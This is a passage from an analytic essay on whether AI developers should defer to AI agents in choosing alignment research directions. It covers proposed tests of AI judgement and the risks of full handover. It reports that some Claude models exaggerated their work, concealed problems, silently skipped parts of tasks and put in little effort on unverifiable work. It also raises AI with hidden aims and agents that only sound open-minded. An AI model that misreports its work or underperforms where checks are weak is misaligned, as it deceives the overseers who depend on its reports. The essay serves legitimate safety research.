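Before relying on the agents, the developer would test them, perhaps by training them only on data from before 2020. It would check whether they forecast later events better than people can, and whether they discover the main results of later research. In Clymer's view, the developer should defer if the agents reach better conclusions than people otherwise would, even if their advice isn't perfect.

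Researchers have already run small tests of both kinds. Wen, Si and colleagues trained a model that was better than specialists at predicting which of two methods would work. Si, Chu and colleagues' agent rarely reconstructed the methods of papers published after its training ended. A stronger model might do much better, but an AI could also pass that test just by learning which methods are fashionable in the field.

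Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raises a more basic objection in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a related post by Clymer. He asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones. He imagines a funder that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away. It holds an essay contest to find its mistakes, but its judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the funder thought. An AI trained on those judges' decisions would learn to argue that the risk is small.

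Clymer replies that people could proceed in small steps. An AI that faithfully imitated a top researcher working for three months could help build and check one that imitated six months of work, then a year, and eventually decades. Another participant objects that some thinking can't be divided this way, and says an organisation called Ought tried something similar without success. Clymer then describes the scheme as an illustration and expects developers to train AI mainly on tasks with known answers. That leaves open whether the skills learned on those tasks would carry over to questions without known answers.

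Yudkowsky's judges reward conclusions, whereas Clymer's graders would score reasoning on questions where they have no favourite answer. This should remove some of the bias. But an agent could learn to sound open-minded without being so, and one of Clymer's readers points out that telling the difference takes time and expertise. The forecasting test is the most valuable part of the proposal because forecasts are scored against what actually happens, so sounding impressive doesn't help.

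### Work that only looks right

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says he thinks "slop", or work that looks fine at first glance but isn't, is more likely to lead to disaster than a hostile AI. In Wentworth's scenario, a developer asks an AI how to align a much more capable successor, receives a plausible but wrong answer, and builds the successor. Asking the AI to criticise its own plan first might not help, because arguments that sound good to a particular team are easier to find than a real solution, and the criticism could be slop too.

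In an earlier post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth blames the customer more than the AI. The post opens with a video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another. People who know as little as this client can't tell an expert from a charlatan, and may misunderstand even a good expert. They also can't learn by trial and error, because they don't notice when they have failed. Wentworth's remedy is for people to learn more about the problem themselves, since each improvement in their understanding, even short of full expertise, makes them somewhat more likely to spot a bad answer.

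A reviewer of that post replies that it is easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. If this were mostly false, a person who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than a person with a wrong solution. The reply is persuasive for proofs and many experiments, but less so for research directions, because the specialists in Wen, Si and colleagues' study saw both ideas and picked the better one no more often than chance. The reviewer also thinks that outsourcing would be safe only for a cautious developer that moved one step at a time and thought for a long time about each proposal.

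*Anti-Slop Interventions?* is more hopeful about the incentives. It finds Wentworth's account plausible and suggests that it gives capabilities and alignment researchers a common interest. Customers don't want slop either, but they will notice a broken program sooner than a research strategy that fails years later.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) gives some evidence of slop from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt reports that on large tasks that were hard to check, the models often exaggerated what they had done and played down problems. When asked to reproduce a published paper and run further tests, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On conceptual and writing tasks that no program could score, the models barely seemed to try.

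Asking a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions usually got an honest "no". A separate AI reviewer also helped, though misleading write-ups sometimes convinced it too. A researcher given a case for A can therefore learn something by asking the AI which parts of the comparison it didn't do.

These are mainly one person's impressions of two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Greenblatt deliberately gave them unusually difficult work. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that such behaviour would be much rarer on tasks like these within a year, but that something similar would very probably persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it. Choosing a research direction is such a task.

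*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is more reassuring about the models of its time, saying that people could still understand what the models were doing by reviewing it directly. This is compatible with Greenblatt's experience, because a person who is able to see that an AI skipped half the work may still not check.

### Hiring someone better than yourself

People already depend on work that they couldn't do themselves. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind compares AI-driven alignment research to hiring. Managers want the most competent people they can find, including people more competent than themselves, because the work will then tend to go better. Managers who are bad at evaluating work risk hiring someone whose work only looks good, but they try to reduce that risk instead of refusing to hire anyone.

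The comparison gives good reason to think that people can benefit from expertise they lack, but weaker reason to hand over the choice of direction. A group leader who hires a specialist in internal signals gets help with A and can still decide that the group should pursue H. The DeepMind researcher also objects to describing the company's plan as having AI do its alignment research, which he considers as misleading as describing a manager's plan as "hire people and have them do the work".

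Managers also know much more about people than about AI systems. As Carlsmith notes, they often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good research, and similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get. A human candidate usually has colleagues who have worked with them for years and can describe their habits, while a new model has none.

Another difference is scale. One critic of the comparison imagines hiring ten thousand copies of the same person, thinking 50 times faster than everyone else, and putting some of them in charge of recruitment. If they were poor judges of character, they could fill the organisation with bad hires before anyone noticed. The DeepMind researcher replies that the heads of large companies already manage far more people than they can check, and that human employees also flatter their bosses and hide mistakes.

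That is true, but employees don't all make the same mistakes, whereas copies of one model often do. The hiring comparison works best when a developer uses an AI as one of several different advisers, and worst when copies of one model propose the directions, review them and choose their own successor.

### Handing over nearly everything

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), also by Greenblatt, considers the most extreme case. In full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle other dangers and make the strategic decisions. People trust them with everything and could no longer prevent a disaster if the systems turned against humans. Deference can also be partial. An AI might run a whole research programme on internal signals while people still decide its share of the budget.

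Greenblatt expects full deference to become hard to avoid, because a developer that relies on human labour will fall far behind one that doesn't. If developers can't gain more time, Greenblatt thinks deferring in a hurry is probably their best option, but that it would be hugely risky and more time would be much better.

Greenblatt would hand over safety research and strategy to AI systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate them. Such systems are easier to oversee than more capable ones and less likely to have hidden aims. They would also do less damage if someone stole them. These first systems would work out whether more capable successors would be safe to build before anyone builds them.

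One objection is that smarter systems would get the work done sooner. Greenblatt replies that people will need months to prepare for the handover anyway. Suppose that preparation takes four months and the work that follows would take people 20 months. AI systems that are 20 times faster would finish everything in five months, and systems that are 500 times faster would finish in just over four. The extra speed saves less than a month, which is too little to justify a more dangerous handover.

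An honest AI without hidden aims would still be unfit for this role if it had poor research taste. Greenblatt also requires good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent, and real effort on work that nobody can check. The AI has to sustain both through the equivalent of years or decades of human work, without drifting into strange beliefs that its copies reinforce in one another.

The first systems don't have to be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned. Greenblatt calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". He guesses that systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only a month or so of lead over other dangers. But nobody knows how good the first systems have to be, and Greenblatt is only fairly confident that such a basin exists. If it doesn't, small flaws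 in judgement could grow from one generation to the next.

Greenblatt suggests the judgement of top human experts as a target. Those experts disagree strongly with one another, but Greenblatt argues that any of several thoughtful people with very different views would probably do well enough, because poor choices within that range would more often waste time than cause a catastrophe. With so much labour available, the AI systems could also pursue several experts' favourite directions at once. For our researcher, this means that an AI need not be right about A and H if it has enough labour to try both.

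Greenblatt proposes several tests of an AI's judgement:

- The AI could work on a field that people understand better than alignment, starting from an early stage of its history, with later results left out of its training.
- It could try to reproduce or improve on research that safety organisations never published, which it can't have memorised.
- Developers could train versions of it with deliberately weaker supervision. If these did almost as well on harder tasks, there would be more reason to expect good work on tasks that nobody can supervise.
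- It could carry out a long trial project. If developers planned to rely on it for five months, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of human work.

The long trial is most like the real task, but people might need years to judge four years of conceptual work. Greenblatt therefore doesn't expect these tests to give high assurance. Instead, developers should defer once their best guess is that deferring is better than the alternatives, a threshold Greenblatt calls the indifference point.

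This is a reasonable rule for a developer with no good options, but it doesn't set a fixed standard of safety. If a rival is about to release something worse, the rule could favour handing over to an AI that has a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster. A developer can also create that situation by hurrying. So whether a handover is justified depends partly on how good the AI is and partly on whether the developer could have gained more time.

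### The cost of keeping the choice

Refusing to defer also has risks. Carlsmith worries most about AI rapidly improving AI capabilities while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labour. People would then run out of time, unless safety turned out to need little work or developers held back.

Suppose the researcher takes two weeks to choose a direction and 24 weeks to pursue it. Choosing takes 8% of the time, so an AI that chose instantly would save little time. If agents cut the 24 weeks to one, choosing takes two-thirds of the time. The group can then complete about 17 projects a year if the researcher chooses each one, or 52 if an AI does. If no project could do harm, the AI's choices would need to be only a third as valuable, on average, for the group to achieve as much.

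Refusing could slow the group less than that estimate suggests. The researcher could spend the same two weeks choosing ten directions, which the agents would pursue one after another. The group would complete about 43 projects a year, and the AI's choices would have to be 83% as valuable as the researcher's to match that. But the researcher would choose the tenth direction without knowing what the first nine had found. Letting an AI reorder a list that people have approved would partly make up for this, with much less deference.

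Faster research also produces more mistakes. If one project in 50 wrongly convinces a developer that a model is safe, a group that completes 17 projects a year makes this mistake about once every three years, and a group that completes 52 makes it about once a year. More research is therefore an advantage only if the developer can find the bad results before acting on them.

The other risk of refusing is that people may choose worse directions than the AI would. The evidence from grant panels and conference committees gives no reason to treat human judgement as a safe default. Nobody has shown that safety researchers can pick the directions that will matter for much more capable models, so a group that keeps to H because its senior members prefer it is also relying on untested judgement. This is a reason to test people and the AI in the same way, but it doesn't show that the AI chooses better.

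### What each would need to see

| Position | Evidence needed before handing over | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Ways of judging AI research that work on known answers and seem to carry over to conceptual questions | AI agents do well on safety tasks with measurable success, but there is little evidence on conceptual questions |
| Clymer | Better forecasts than people make, rediscovery of research left out of training, and honest reporting | AI predicts well which of two methods will work, but an older model rarely reconstructed the methods of new papers |
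| Greenblatt | Judgement like that of top experts and real effort on work nobody can check, or a best guess that every alternative is worse | Early 2026 models often exaggerated their work, and no published trial covers years of safety research |
| Wentworth | People who understand the problem well enough to notice a wrong answer | Experienced safety researchers still disagree about which proposals are better |

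Wentworth's condition is the only one that a better AI can't meet alone. Meeting it also makes the others easier to meet, since someone has to decide whether Carlsmith's experiments carry over to strategy and whether Greenblatt's trial project went well. A developer that stopped training its own researchers because AI did most of the work would lose the people it needs to judge whether to hand over the rest.

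On this evidence, a developer can reasonably let AI agents choose the methods and experiments for a safety problem if people have selected the problem and checked the measures. The developer doesn't yet have grounds to let the agents select the problems. The hiring comparison supports the same division, because managers usually give a new colleague a project before putting them in charge of a department.

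The developer could collect some of the missing evidence by letting AI choose a random sample of its smaller safety projects while people choose the rest. Assessors would judge the results without knowing who had chosen each project. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% would take about 40 projects in each group. That is far too many for one researcher who spends six months on each project, but a large developer whose agents finish a project in a week could run them within a year. The developer would learn who chooses better among problems whose results people can already judge. It would still be uncertain whether the same chooser would be better at preparing for models that don't exist yet.
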